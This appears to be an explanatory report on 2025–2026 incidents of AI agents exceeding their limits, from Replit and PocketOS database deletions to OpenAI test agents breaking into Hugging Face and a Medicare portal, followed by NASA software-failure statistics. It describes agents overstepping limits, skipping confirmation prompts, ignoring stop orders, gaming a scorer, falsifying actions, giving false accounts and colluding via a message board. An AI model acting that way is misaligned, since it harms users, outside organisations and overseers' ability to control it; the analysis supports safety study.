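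A rule such as "ask before deleting anything" is an *instruction* in that text. It makes a deletion less likely, but nothing blocks a command that breaks it. An *enforced permission* is a check by other software, such as the operating system or a database, which refuses a forbidden command whatever the model generates.

Permissions are less precise than instructions. A database can be set to refuse all deletions, but it usually can't be set to refuse only the ones the user doesn't want. An instruction can make that distinction, as in "delete only the duplicates", but the agent may not follow it, because the other text it reads also influences what it does.

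### Replit and the code freeze

Replit sells a service that builds software from descriptions in ordinary language. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for people in the software business, spent nine days building an app with it and posted about the experience on X. On 18 July, in a post that The Stack reproduces, he wrote that Replit's agent had deleted the entire database during a code freeze, a period in which nobody may change the software.

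The freeze and a rule in the project's settings file were both instructions to the agent, and Replit had no function for locking the code. The rule required the agent to get explicit permission before making any changes and to show every proposed change first, according to heise's *Artificial intelligence*. Replit also used a single database for previews, testing and live data, so the agent could reach the live records while it worked on the app.

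In Lemkin's screenshots, quoted by heise, the agent said that the database had appeared empty and that it had "panicked" and run `npm run db:push`, a command that usually changes a database's structure to match the code. Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze* quotes other screenshots, in which the agent said it had lost data on 1,206 executives and "1,196+" companies.

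It also told Lemkin that he could not get the data back because it had destroyed every version of the database. He tried a rollback anyway, and it worked, according to his 19 July post quoted in The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025). Replit's quick-start guide already stated that a rollback reverses database changes, but according to SaaStr, the agent had no access to Replit's documentation on backups. That could explain the false statement without any intent to deceive, but a user who believed the statement might have given up on recoverable data.

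Lemkin also accused the agent of producing fake data, fake reports and false test results. TechTarget dates this complaint to 17 July, the day before he reported the deletion. In a later video he described a database of 4,000 fictional people, which The Register lists as a separate error. Some retellings have merged the fabrication with the deletion. *When AI Agents Fail, People Ask the Wrong Question About Why* (Huang, 2026) states that the agent fabricated the 4,000 records to cover up the deletion, but Lemkin's posts, as reported at the time, do not support this.

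Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed on 20 July that the agent had deleted data from the production database. In a post that NDTV quotes, he wrote that this was "unacceptable and should never be possible", and he promised a refund and a post-mortem. Much of the rest of the account relies on statements by Lemkin or the agent.

| Detail | Who vouches for it |
|---|---|
| The agent deleted live data | Lemkin and Replit's chief executive |
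| The numbers of executives and companies | The agent, later repeated by SaaStr |
| The command it ran, and that it "panicked" | The agent |
| The false claim about recovery, and the successful rollback | Lemkin |
| Fake reports and 4,000 fictional people | Lemkin |
| Eleven warnings in capital letters | Lemkin |

It is unclear what Lemkin's eleven warnings forbade. SaaStr links them to unauthorised code changes, whereas The Register quotes his remark about them straight after mentioning the fictional people.

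The agent's account is the least reliable. The agent wrote that it had destroyed "months of work", but Lemkin had been building the app for nine days. heise reports that the app was a demonstration containing real data and that Lemkin lost about 100 hours of work.

Replit responded by separating test databases from live ones. Its documentation, *Production Databases*, now states that the agent "is not able to modify the production database", so permissions enforce a limit that the agent was previously only instructed to follow. Enforcing the freeze was harder. On 20 July Lemkin reported that the agent had broken it again within seconds of his first request that day. Replit announced a mode that lets users plan with the agent without it changing anything, but SaaStr doubted that this was a true freeze.

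### A laboratory agent that took "continue" as permission

The best-documented case comes from an epidemiology group at the University of Cincinnati that ran six AI agents. In *Ambient Persuasion in a Deployed AI Agent*, Cuadros and Maiga (2026) reconstruct the case from command logs, messages and file comparisons. The primary agent, which used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, handled daily operations. An oversight agent, which used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, reviewed its work.

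The primary agent could run any command that its user account allowed. Its written guidelines told it to ask first about anything it was unsure about, but also to "be resourceful before asking". No rule covered installing software.

The dispute was over a tool that lets agents work with Google's email, calendar and documents. It comes with "skills", which are folders of instructions that extend what an agent can do. Times in the table are measured from when the laboratory's head forwarded a social-media thread about the tool for discussion.

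| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 6 hours before | The primary agent recommends installing the tool. The oversight agent objects, the head of the lab agrees to defer, and the primary agent acknowledges an order to stand down |
| 0–2 minutes | Asked for insights from the day, the primary agent presents the tool as the solution to the lab's technical problems |
| 2–3 minutes | The head of the lab says "continué". The agent replies that it will install "with your approval" and starts at once |
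| 4 minutes | After a confirmation prompt blocks the first attempt, it repeats the command with an option that skips the prompt. This installs 107 skills and overwrites the register of the lab's own 17 |
| 7 minutes | It installs another part of the tool for the whole computer |
| 10 minutes | It tries to install more software as an administrator, and the operating system refuses |
| 12 minutes | The head of the lab asks what it is installing and writes "Stop". It stops |
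| 18 hours | The oversight agent finds and removes the computer-wide package |
| 3 days | A full review finds the 107 skill folders and the overwritten register |

The order to stand down was still in force when the head said "Continué", and such an ambiguous word was a poor reason to ignore it. The head usually used the word to mean "keep talking", though Cuadros and Maiga concede that it could have sounded like mild approval, since the agent had just recommended the tool.

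The human override worked, but it came eight minutes after the agent had overwritten the register. By then the operating system had blocked the most powerful command through an enforced permission, which worked without anyone watching. The confirmation prompt failed because the agent could turn it off.

The damage was small, since the lab's 17 skills were still on the disk and staff rebuilt the register. The slow discovery is more worrying. The oversight agent ran on a different model and had not seen the thread, which probably helped it notice the package. But its first review checked the installed packages and missed the files.

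Cuadros and Maiga suggest that the thread determined which of its conflicting instructions the agent followed. They call this *ambient persuasion*, in which ordinary material, written for people and without hostile intent, precedes an action nobody authorised. The thread cited Google's engineers and described the tool as easy to install and widely adopted. However, Cuadros and Maiga note that most technology announcements do the same, and the agent had already recommended the tool six hours earlier. The lab had run the agent without a similar incident for only about two weeks, a short period for comparison. Testing the idea would require many runs of the same system with and without the thread. Cuadros also built the system and took part in the incident. The logs are therefore good evidence of what the agent did but weak evidence that the thread caused it.

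The agent first told the oversight agent that the installation had failed because a component was missing, and asked for a better way to manage such components. When the head of the lab later questioned it in detail, it described a "catastrophic error" and a breach of orders. The same model gave both accounts of the same event, depending on how someone asked, which is a good reason not to treat the Replit agent's claim that it "panicked" as a finding about what caused that incident.

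After the incident, the lab updated the agent's configuration file with a "zero tolerance" policy on system changes. The agent acknowledged the policy, as it had acknowledged the earlier order to stand down. The paper recommends stronger measures, with software enforcing a refusal once someone has made it and each increase in privilege requiring new approval.

### The inbox that outgrew its instructions

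In February 2026, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, asked an agent called OpenClaw to look through her email and suggest what to archive or delete. She told it to take no action until she said so. It deleted hundreds of messages, according to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*. She sent commands from her phone telling it to stop, but it carried on. She then ran to the computer it was working on and shut down its processes by hand.

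The evidence is Yue's own account and the screenshots she published, which Slashdot's *Meta AI Security Researcher Said an OpenClaw Agent Ran Amok* mentions. She thought the size of the inbox caused the problem. A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once. When a session exceeds that limit, the program running the model replaces older text with a summary, a step called *compaction*. If the summary leaves out a rule, the rule no longer affects what the agent does.

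Yue had tried the agent for weeks on a small test inbox without trouble. Some invented numbers show why this would have told her little. Suppose the model can take in 150,000 words and an average email has 300. A test inbox of 200 emails contains 60,000 words, so compaction never happens. An inbox of 10,000 emails contains three million words, enough to fill the space 20 times. If each summary has a 95% chance of keeping the rule, the chance that it survives 20 summaries is

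0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36.

Yue was not certain of her explanation. She had deleted every "be proactive" instruction she could find in the agent's files beforehand, but thought she might have missed one. Lost instructions also do not explain why her new messages failed. A typed "stop" is itself an instruction, and it works only if the program passes it to the model in time and the model then generates nothing more. A typed "stop" was enough in Cincinnati. Shutting down the process works regardless of what the model generates, but Yue could not do that from her phone.

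### Amazon's 13-hour outage

In mid-December 2025, part of Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud business, failed for 13 hours after engineers let the company's Kiro coding agent make changes. The Financial Times reported this in February 2026, citing four unnamed people familiar with the matter. They said the agent had decided it was best to "delete and recreate the environment". The engineers had not required a second person's approval, which such changes normally need.

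Amazon published a reply the next day that blamed "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". The interruption affected only Cost Explorer, which shows customers their spending, in one of 39 regions, and no customer had contacted Amazon about it. The company called the interruption brief but did not say how long it lasted. It has since made peer review mandatory for access to live systems.

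An Amazon spokesperson quoted in PYMNTS's *AWS Denies Report That Service Outage Was Caused by AI Coding Tool* said that Kiro asks for authorisation before acting unless users configure it otherwise. Amazon also told the Financial Times that the engineer involved had "broader permissions than expected".

The two accounts are largely compatible. An agent may have chosen to delete the environment, and a badly configured role may have allowed it to. Amazon did not address in its reply whether the agent made that choice. If it did, the deletion was probably a deviation even though the role permitted it, because there is no sign that anyone had approved removing a service customers were using.

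Amazon employees also told the newspaper that another of the company's AI tools had caused an earlier outage. Amazon answered that this too was user error and had not affected a customer-facing AWS service. In its published reply, it called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false". Its first answer implies that there was an incident, perhaps only an internal one.

### PocketOS: nine seconds

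On 24 April 2026, a coding agent at PocketOS, which makes software for car-rental businesses, deleted the company's live database and its backups. The agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, did this with a single request to Railway, the company that hosted them. There was no time for a person to notice the problem. The deletion took nine seconds, according to Jacobs in *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database*.

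The agent found mismatched login credentials and deleted a storage volume to fix the problem. Business Today's *It took 9 seconds* (2026) quotes the agent's later explanation, in which it wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the test system. The agent also cited a standing rule against destructive commands. As quoted, the rule covers only commands for git, a program that tracks versions of code, so the deletion did not violate its wording. A reasonable person would still have seen that the rule's purpose applied to a database.

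Jer Crane, the founder of PocketOS, blamed the systems around the agent more than the agent itself. Railway's interface accepted the request without requiring confirmation and stored the backups on the same volume as the data. The access token's permissions were also so broad that an agent working on the test system could reach the live one.

PocketOS had a three-month-old backup, and Jacobs describes staff rebuilding bookings made after it from payment records, calendars and emails. Geo News' *AI agent goes rogue, deletes entire production database of company* reports that the company recovered its data two days later. If so, the permanent loss was smaller than it first appeared.

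The Tom's Hardware headline *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* describes a similar loss, but the claim remains unconfirmed.

### Harm to the party that deployed the agent

Zhang and Jiang (2026), in *Owner-Harm*, define this kind of damage formally. The *owner* is whoever deploys an agent, gives it access to resources and answers for what it does. Let *U*(*s*) measure how good a situation *s* is for the owner. Actions that turn situation *s*₀ into *s*′ cause owner-harm if

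*U*(*s*′) < *U*(*s*₀)

and at least one of the actions caused the change. The paper's eight categories include destroying the owner's assets, exposing private data and taking consequential actions without the required confirmation. It gives the example of a Meta agent that posted to an internal forum without authorisation in March 2026, exposing operational data for two hours.

This definition of owner-harm does not consider whether the agent had permission. It covers a deletion that the owner ordered and later regrets, but not the blocked administrator command in Cincinnati, even though that command was a deviation. Whether an agent did damage is therefore a separate question from whether it exceeded its scope.

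Zhang and Jiang also found that their safety system caught all 176 harmful requests in a test of agents helping criminals, but only 4 of 27 attacks that turned an agent against its own user. Attacks against the user are not necessarily harder to detect, since a general-purpose language model, used as a judge without special rules, caught about 60% in both tests. All 27 attacks involved someone manipulating the agent, so the result is weak evidence about cases like Replit or PocketOS, which involved no attacker.

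Some of the harm reached people who had not deployed an agent. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* reports that some of PocketOS's clients could find no records for people arriving to collect their rental cars. No account of these cases mentions an injury or a danger to health. But several cases became public only because the user posted about them online. A hospital or factory would have less reason to do that, so the lack of reports from such places is weak evidence that agents caused no physical harm in 2026.

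### Chains of operations or ordinary access failures?

Huang argues that human oversight fails in such cases because it operates at the wrong level. A user authorises a task in ordinary language, while the system controls individual operations, such as commands. The harm comes from the combined outcome of many operations, which nobody approved as a whole. A record might list 47 steps that a user approved without showing their combined result. Huang therefore favours tools that have users approve the intended result before work begins, and cites a Google DeepMind proposal not to delegate any task whose outcome cannot be checked automatically.

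Amazon, by contrast, says its outage was an access-control failure that any developer tool could have caused. Cuadros and Maiga accept that a similar explanation, which they call unsafe engineering, is partly correct for their own case.

| Case | What did the damage | What would probably have prevented it |
|---|---|---|
| Replit | One database command, by the agent's account | No access to live data |
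| Cincinnati | An installation that skipped the prompt | A block on installing software without a person's approval |
| Yue's inbox | Hundreds of deletions | Permission to read email but not delete it |
| Amazon | Deleting an environment, by the reported account | A second person's approval |
| PocketOS | One request to Railway | A token valid only for the test system |

The five cases fit the argument about chains poorly. None shows harm building up from steps that a careful person would have approved one by one, although this could well happen. At Replit, PocketOS and apparently Amazon, a single operation did most of the damage, and a check on that operation would have been enough. The Cincinnati agent did follow a chain, using a more powerful command after each failure, but its orders already forbade the first step. Yue's agent repeated one forbidden action.

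Huang is more persuasive on the difference between a task and the means used to do it. Asking an agent to fix a service does not authorise it to delete the service first. Huang also points out that neither Lemkin's nor Yue's software treated the user's limit as one that had to last.

Access control explains the damage better, and every restriction in the table is ordinary engineering practice. Yue wanted only suggestions, so her agent did not need permission to delete. But Amazon's comparison with other developer tools overlooks that an agent can generate a deletion nobody requested, while a conventional script with excessive permissions does harm only when someone puts a deletion into it or runs it in the wrong place. The same excess permission is therefore more dangerous when an agent has it, and engineers have reason to give an agent less access than they would give a trusted colleague.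 At Amazon, employees said, the AI tools had the same permissions as the people using them.

Access controls also have limits. They could not have prevented the Replit agent's false statement about recovery, because an agent needs no special permission to write a sentence to the user. An agent must also have permission to do its work. Replit's agent can no longer modify a live database directly, but it can delete a table from the test version, and Replit applies that change to the live database when the user publishes the app. The user can test the result in a preview first or restore the live database afterwards, but both help only if the user notices that something is missing.

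## AI agents that left their tests and tasks: Hugging Face, Medicare and others, 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a New York company that hosts AI models and datasets. A month earlier, another OpenAI agent had entered a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health scheme. The Australian government did not learn of it for almost three months. Unlike Replit's or PocketOS's users, the affected organisations had not deployed the agents, so they could not set limits on them or switch them off.

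### The task and its limits

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, was running a test called ExploitGym that measures how well a model can attack software. Each agent gets a program with a known security flaw and must use it to obtain a secret code, called the flag. Two staff members of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, later investigated how the agents had behaved. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report that the instructions restricted each agent to the intended flaw and told it that any other method would count as a failure. OpenAI also meant to keep the agents off the internet and apart from one another.

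OpenAI had switched off the filters that stop its products from helping with dangerous hacking, because the filters would have hidden what the models could do. According to OpenAI's technical report of August 2026, the agents also lacked the standing instructions and automatic reviews that OpenAI uses in its products. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release. It had trained this model to be persistent and to work with other agents. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public can use in a more restricted form.

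With these safeguards off, the sealed test environment was the main protection for everyone else, and it failed.

OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents. About 1,200 of them found an improvised message board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files on it between 8 and 13 July. About 700 later joined the attack. "Tens of thousands" presumably means at least 20,000, so at most about 6% of the agents used the board and 3.5% joined the attack. But of the 533 agents active on the board as the attack gathered pace, more than 90% joined. The low overall share is therefore a poor guide to how an agent behaves once it meets others that are already breaking the rules.

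### Why the agents attacked Hugging Face

Many of the tasks were impossible to complete in the intended way, and these caused most of the trouble. OpenAI describes the agents as trying to cheat by finding the solutions online, but Wijk and colleagues think they were mainly trying to understand the program that would score their work. Agents on the board had already worked out how to produce the flag, but they wrongly believed the scorer would read the record of their actions and disqualify them for getting it in the wrong way. They searched Hugging Face for other runs of the test that might reveal how the scorer worked.

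The remedy depends on who is right. Keeping the answers off the internet would remove the attraction if OpenAI is right. If Wijk and colleagues are right, it would help more to remove impossible tasks, or to give agents credit for reporting that a task can't be done. Such a report would be a form of safe stopping, which the test did not reward.

In their written reasoning, agents acknowledged that the attack was out of scope and unethical. According to Wijk and colleagues, they joined anyway because they expected the board's research to be useful and were inclined to help their "peers". But a model's written reasoning may not reliably explain why it acts. The investigators also had to rely on GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of the material, and could not rule out that a model involved in the attack had misled them about it. About 7% of the transcripts contained actions that an agent had falsified,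 though every example the investigators found was a small trial.

The investigation was only partly independent. OpenAI did not pay for it but could remove non-public information from the report, and the agreed questions did not cover the extent of the break-in or whether OpenAI's safeguards were effective. The investigators had six days at OpenAI's offices, while the Australian bureau that examined Qantas Flight 72 took three years. The account of what the agents did is fairly solid because it rests on a huge body of messages, but the account of why they did it is preliminary.

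### Two months of warnings

OpenAI's report includes a series of earlier events that its staff either missed or did not treat as serious enough.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 8 May | An agent in training gets a task it cannot do without the internet, and tries unsuccessfully to get access |
| 12–13 May | Agents begin leaving one another notes |
| 26 May | Agents reach the internet. An internal team notices such activity at about this time |
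| 27 June | After an alert, staff trace unusual activity to an ExploitGym test and find the notes. The staff on call advise that the test need not stop |
| 4–5 July | Agents overload an internal service. Staff discover that agents have taken control of it and shut it down |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its cybersecurity tests |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces a break-in by an unknown party |
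| 19 July | An alert about a different break-in, on OpenAI's own systems, starts an investigation |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects the two events, informs Hugging Face and blocks the test |

OpenAI concedes that, "with the benefit of hindsight", some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. Metz and Stone also quote that phrase in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack*. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says more bluntly that the company missed and failed to act on several warnings.

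Staff can fairly be excused for missing the danger in the notes in May, which might have looked like a curiosity without hindsight. That excuse is weaker for 27 June, because by then they knew that agents in a hacking test were communicating with one another and using an internal service in a way nobody had approved. They had two weeks to act before the attack, while the crews in the aviation cases had seconds. OpenAI could also have stopped the test, as it showed on 20 July.

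One reason is that what some people knew did not reach others, as had happened at Boeing and the FAA. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response did not know in early July about the message board or what it implied. They fixed the weakness the agents had used and restarted the tests, and the agents then found another weakness.

The attack on Hugging Face seems to have faded mainly by itself. Activity dropped on 12 July because many of the agents' runs had ended, including those of the main coordinators, and because the agents had found little useful information about the scorer. OpenAI did not discover its part in the attack until a week after the break-in ended.

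### What it cost Hugging Face

The agents ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's live servers and gained administrator-level control over part of its systems. They copied four private code repositories and some internal data, and collected login credentials for several of the company's services. They also altered a private code repository, but the change never reached the software that customers use. One agent copied a few rows from a private dataset into a public one, and another downloaded a private file from a user's account.

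Agents also used the services of two other companies as staging posts. One company is unnamed, and OpenAI found no evidence of damage there beyond the use of a customer's account. The other is Modal, a cloud company, where agents took over a customer's system. Modal said its own platform was not compromised.

Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and suspected an AI agent, but did not know whose it was. WTOP News' *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models going rogue* (2026) reports that Hugging Face used a Chinese model to fight the attack. Thomas Wolf, its co-founder and chief science officer, argued afterwards that defenders need models that anyone can download, because they need access to powerful models within hours or even minutes. Hugging Face distributes such models and so has a commercial interest in this conclusion, but it had also just faced the situation he described.

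Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical account, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had been somewhat cautious. This probably limited the damage, but it can't have saved the company much work. A company that finds an intruder in its systems has to replace its credentials and check its servers before it can know what the intruder was trying to do. For at least four days after its announcement, Hugging Face had to do this without knowing whom to ask about the agent.

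Such an inquiry can be expensive. Wijk and colleagues used roughly $400,000 worth of OpenAI's computing credits in six days just to work out how the agents had behaved.

### US government websites

OpenAI's customers lost no data in the July attack, and no one is known to have been injured. But the company then reviewed its records and found that its agents had also gone beyond their instructions on public websites.

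*OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) describes two examples from the summer. Agents working with a US Department of Education site found developer keys and used them to collect data, all of it already public. Other agents took public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial markets regulator, and posted it elsewhere online without instructions to do so. Both agencies said they had found no harm. Transluce, an organisation that evaluates AI, said that agents apparently from OpenAI had also tried and failed to hack into an Education Department website. OpenAI has not confirmed this.

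The incidents also benefited the public. OpenAI reported the flaws its agents had used, so the software's maker could repair them. When OpenAI later tested its defences, its agents found a dangerous flaw in Brotli, a data-compression tool used in much of the web's software. Brotli's developers have since released corrected versions.

### Medicare: 83 days before the first email

The Medicare case did less technical damage than the Hugging Face attack, but OpenAI took far longer to tell anyone. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the delay from emails and text messages released to the Australian parliament.

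An internal OpenAI agent, running without the usual safeguards of a public model, had the task of researching medical spending. It tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, then got into a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare.

| Date in Australia | Event | Days since the access |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June, 4–5 am | The agent enters the portal | 0 |
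| 12 August | By now OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident internally | 54 |
| 10 September, 2.42 am | OpenAI emails Services Australia | 83 |
| 11 September, 2.12 pm | The agency's security staff see the email | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirm that the portal has a flaw | 88 |
| 19 September | The Prime Minister's office and the national cybersecurity bodies have been told | 92 |

Prime Minister Anthony Albanese gave the date of the access as 18 June, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* (2026). This is consistent with the 19 June date, because early morning in eastern Australia is still the previous day in the United States.

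There is no record that OpenAI knew about the Medicare access during the first 54 days. It found the incident while searching what it called "billions" of past runs, a review it began after the Hugging Face attack. Without that attack, the Medicare access might have stayed undiscovered. The next 29 days are harder to defend. OpenAI may have needed some of that time to check what had happened, but it could have sent Services Australia a short warning first. Until the agency's staff knew of the flaw, anyone else could have attacked its portal in the same way.

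OpenAI sent the email to an address where members of the public report security problems, under a heading that called the matter a "security vulnerability". The email explained that an OpenAI model had read files on the server and created a small file there. Nobody at the agency looked at it for almost 36 hours, and the news took another week to reach the Prime Minister's office. OpenAI accounts for 83 of the 92 days, and the Australian government for the other nine.

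Albanese made the incident public in New York on 23 September. He said he was extremely concerned and that OpenAI had taken too long to reveal it, according to ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026). OpenAI admitted at an Australian inquiry in October that its initial responses "fell short", Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026) reports. The government set up a taskforce and a rapid review, and released the correspondence on 23 November.

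According to OpenAI's email, the agent reached parts of internal program files and settings, and a list of files. Kanchwala (2026), in *OpenAI Breached Australia's Government Health Portal, PM Albanese Calls It 'Unacceptable'*, adds that it reached aggregate data, which are totals and averages that do not identify anyone. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent reached patient records, personal information or credentials, or that it deleted anything.

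Báo Mới's *Australia xem xét ban hành luật quy định trách nhiệm hình sự* (2026), a Vietnamese report, lists credentials among the data retrieved. It relies on other publications, so OpenAI's email is the better source on this point, though OpenAI has an obvious interest in the answer. Australia's signals intelligence agency is carrying out a forensic investigation, which could settle whether credentials were retrieved.

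OpenAI acknowledged in its email that the model made the server carry out instructions and wrote a file to it. Reading a web page does neither, so it is implausible that the agent merely read published information. Thinkable Review's *Why We Must Tackle AI through Laws, not Bureaucratic Regulations* raises that possibility in questioning whether the agent hacked the portal at all.

By late October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). That number covers incidents of any size, and some may have been trivial, but it suggests that Hugging Face and Medicare are just the two best-known cases.

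### What it cost OpenAI

Developers run cybersecurity tests to learn what a model can do, so that they can prepare suitable safeguards before release. An agent that spends the test trying to fool the scorer makes the results unreliable. The agents in July therefore harmed their own project as well as an outside company.

The agents also damaged OpenAI's own research systems. Staff had to remove 22 administrator accounts that agents had created and completely rebuild a group of servers. By 25 July OpenAI had stopped training and using the research model responsible and the models derived from it.

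A second halt followed in September. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) connects it to 20 September, when a research model got out of a restricted training environment, and reports that OpenAI's kill switch failed. Condon places the decision hours after OpenAI's 25 September disclosure about government websites. OpenAI resumed training on 1 October, by its own count "11 days" after the pause began, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*. That suggests the pause began on 20 September. The company may have stopped some work immediately and announced a wider halt later.

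During the pause, OpenAI restricted internet access and had teams of agents try to break out of its test environments. The agents succeeded several times, and OpenAI fixed the weaknesses they found. It also improved its shutdown systems. On 22 October, METR and Redwood Research reported further weaknesses from a review earlier in the year, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed those that affected its products' safeguards, but the two organisations had not checked the fixes.

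So far OpenAI's losses are modest for a company of its size, and much smaller than those of Cruise, whose accident led to the end of its robotaxi business. But OpenAI said in September that it expected to have to "hit pause" again.

### Anthropic's breaches and the deceived strangers

Tests by OpenAI's competitor Anthropic also reached real targets. Days after the Hugging Face attack became public, Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had compromised three unnamed organisations during misconfigured evaluations. It disclosed a fourth case in September.

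The word "misconfigured" suggests a different kind of failure. OpenAI had put up barriers, and its agents defeated them. If Anthropic's description is accurate, its staff set up the tests wrongly, and a careful check beforehand might have prevented this. The difference mattered little to the organisations whose systems were broken into.

Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, has reported agents deceiving real people. Network barriers are of limited use against this because an agent whose work includes writing to people has to be able to reach them. Access controls also could not have stopped the Replit agent's false statement.

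### Lost control or a badly run test?

Some people regard the Hugging Face attack as an early example of humans losing control of AI. One of the METR and Redwood investigators, writing in a personal capacity on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called it "a major warning shot" and possibly the last one we get. OpenAI has also called it a "warning shot", according to *OpenAI calls Hugging Face cyber breach ‘warning shot’ over autonomous AI agents* (Avcioglu, 2026).

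Hannes Cools, a social scientist at the University of Amsterdam, blamed OpenAI. He told the Associated Press in July, in a story carried by WTOP News, that switching off safeguards is a human decision and that describing an AI as "going rogue" deflects some criticism from the company. Thinkable Review reports that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent similarly refused to let OpenAI blame "a bunch of agents".

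Cools is right about who switched off the safeguards, and the warnings in May and June strengthen his case. But the August investigation found that the instructions in the prompt prohibited the kind of shortcut the agents spent days looking for, which contradicts his claim that the AI had followed those instructions.

OpenAI gives some support to both sides. It calls the incident an "outlier scenario" that required impossible tasks, very persistent models and messages between agents at the same time. In a new test, its models were over 100 times less likely to attack the surrounding systems when they ran with ChatGPT's normal instructions and software. This is good evidence that the set-up mattered. But a hundredth of 700 agents is still seven, and in July a single agent found the credentials that the others then used. OpenAI's customers also run far more agents than one test does.

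The fault lay in the agents' training as well as in the test. When the company reviewed its training records, it found that agents had sometimes earned a reward after getting around the restrictions on their environment, and that they did this more and more often over one training run. Better barriers would not remove this habit, because training had created it.

The Medicare case is also hard to explain as a hacking test gone wrong, because the agent's job was to research medical spending and nobody had asked it to attack anything. But its safeguards were reduced too, so none of the cases here is a well-documented example of an agent with full safeguards doing the same.

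The two readings can be reconciled. The agents did things their developer had forbidden, and the developer didn't notice for days or months, which is a loss of control in the ordinary sense. People had also created the conditions for it and let a test continue after it had gone wrong. The evidence doesn't support the more dramatic claim that the agents were pursuing some purpose of their own against people. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents' deceptions were aimed at an automatic scorer, and most of the activity stopped when the runs ended.

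### Who may be liable

An AI agent is not a legal person, so a court cannot fine or imprison it. Liability has to fall on a company or on people.

Hacking offences usually require intent to gain access without permission, and nobody at OpenAI appears to have intended its agents to enter Hugging Face or the Medicare portal. A prosecutor would have difficulty using such a law. A civil claim would more naturally rest on negligence. Hugging Face would have to show that OpenAI failed to take reasonable care and that this caused a loss, such as the cost of its response. OpenAI's published timeline would help Hugging Face, because it shows that staff knew agents were reaching the internet in late May and decided against stopping a test on 27 June.

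The staff on call that day would be the easiest people to blame, but they had not designed the test environment or chosen to run dangerous models in it. That would make them good candidates for what Elish calls a moral crumple zone.

Users also contributed to the incidents by leaving their Hugging Face credentials where anyone could find them, as did security flaws in Hugging Face's systems and the Medicare portal. A court might reduce damages for such carelessness, but it did not give the agents permission to enter. Thinkable Review compares such an agent to a burglar who leaves only muddy footprints, and argues that governments should hold developers liable for recklessness and negligence and let them work out the precautions. The weakness of this approach is that it works after the event and depends on the victim finding out. Services Australia found out only because OpenAI wrote to it.

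Báo Mới reports that Australia's government may make companies criminally responsible for failing to prevent certain violations, and may create a dedicated AI safety body, with the proposals planned for 2027. The new offence could avoid the problem of intent, but the government would still have to define how careless a company must be to be liable, and enforce the law against firms based abroad. Because criminal laws do not normally apply to earlier conduct, the offence would probably come too late for the Medicare case.

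A legal deadline for notifying victims would be simpler to enforce. In the Cruise case, the federal penalties were for incomplete and false reports, not for dragging the pedestrian, partly because it is easier to prove what a company reported than how careful its engineers were. The 29 days between OpenAI's internal record of the Medicare access and its email would also be easier to prove than a lack of care.

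## What counts and tests of many incidents show

A thorough accident investigation shows how one system went beyond its limits, but not whether other systems fail the same way. To learn that, researchers either collect and sort many incidents, or build a test and run it thousands of times. NASA has collected incidents for aerospace software. Most comparable work on AI agents dates from 2026.

### Fifty-five software failures

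In *Historical Aerospace Software Errors Categorized to Influence Fault Tolerance*, Lorraine Prokop, NASA's technical fellow for software, categorizes 55 incidents from 1962 to 2023. Two NASA teams spent two years looking for cases in which software behaved unexpectedly and programmers could, with hindsight, have written it differently. Spacecraft and launch vehicles account for 39 of the incidents, aircraft for eight and missiles for two. The other six come from medicine and commerce. The list includes the Mars Polar Lander, the Milstar launch, DART, Qantas Flight 72, the 737 MAX and Nauka.

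| Outcome | Incidents |
|---|---|
| Deaths | 7 |
| Injuries without deaths | 1 |
| Loss of the vehicle or mission | 19 |
| Early end of the mission | 8 |
| Close call | 12 |
| Delay or loss of service | 8 |

The software produced wrong output in 47 of the 55 incidents (85%), including all seven fatal ones. In the other eight, it crashed or stopped responding. Prokop calls this failing "silent", but Woods and Sarter use the word in a different sense.

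A simple timer can detect a computer that has stopped, and a backup can then take over. Wrong output is harder to catch because it arrives on time and in the right format, as the false angle-of-attack data did on Flight 72. The teams judged that restarting the computer, the usual fix for a software crash, would have helped in only four of the 55 cases, three of which were software crashes.

The fault lay in the program's logic in 58% of the incidents, in stored data such as Milstar's mistyped constant in 16%, in unexpected sensor readings in 15%, and in commands from people in 11%. Ten incidents came from ordinary programming mistakes. In 22 incidents (40%), Prokop thinks extra code could have prevented the outcome. Engineers who test software only against its written requirements are unlikely to notice that this code is missing, because the requirement for it is usually missing too.

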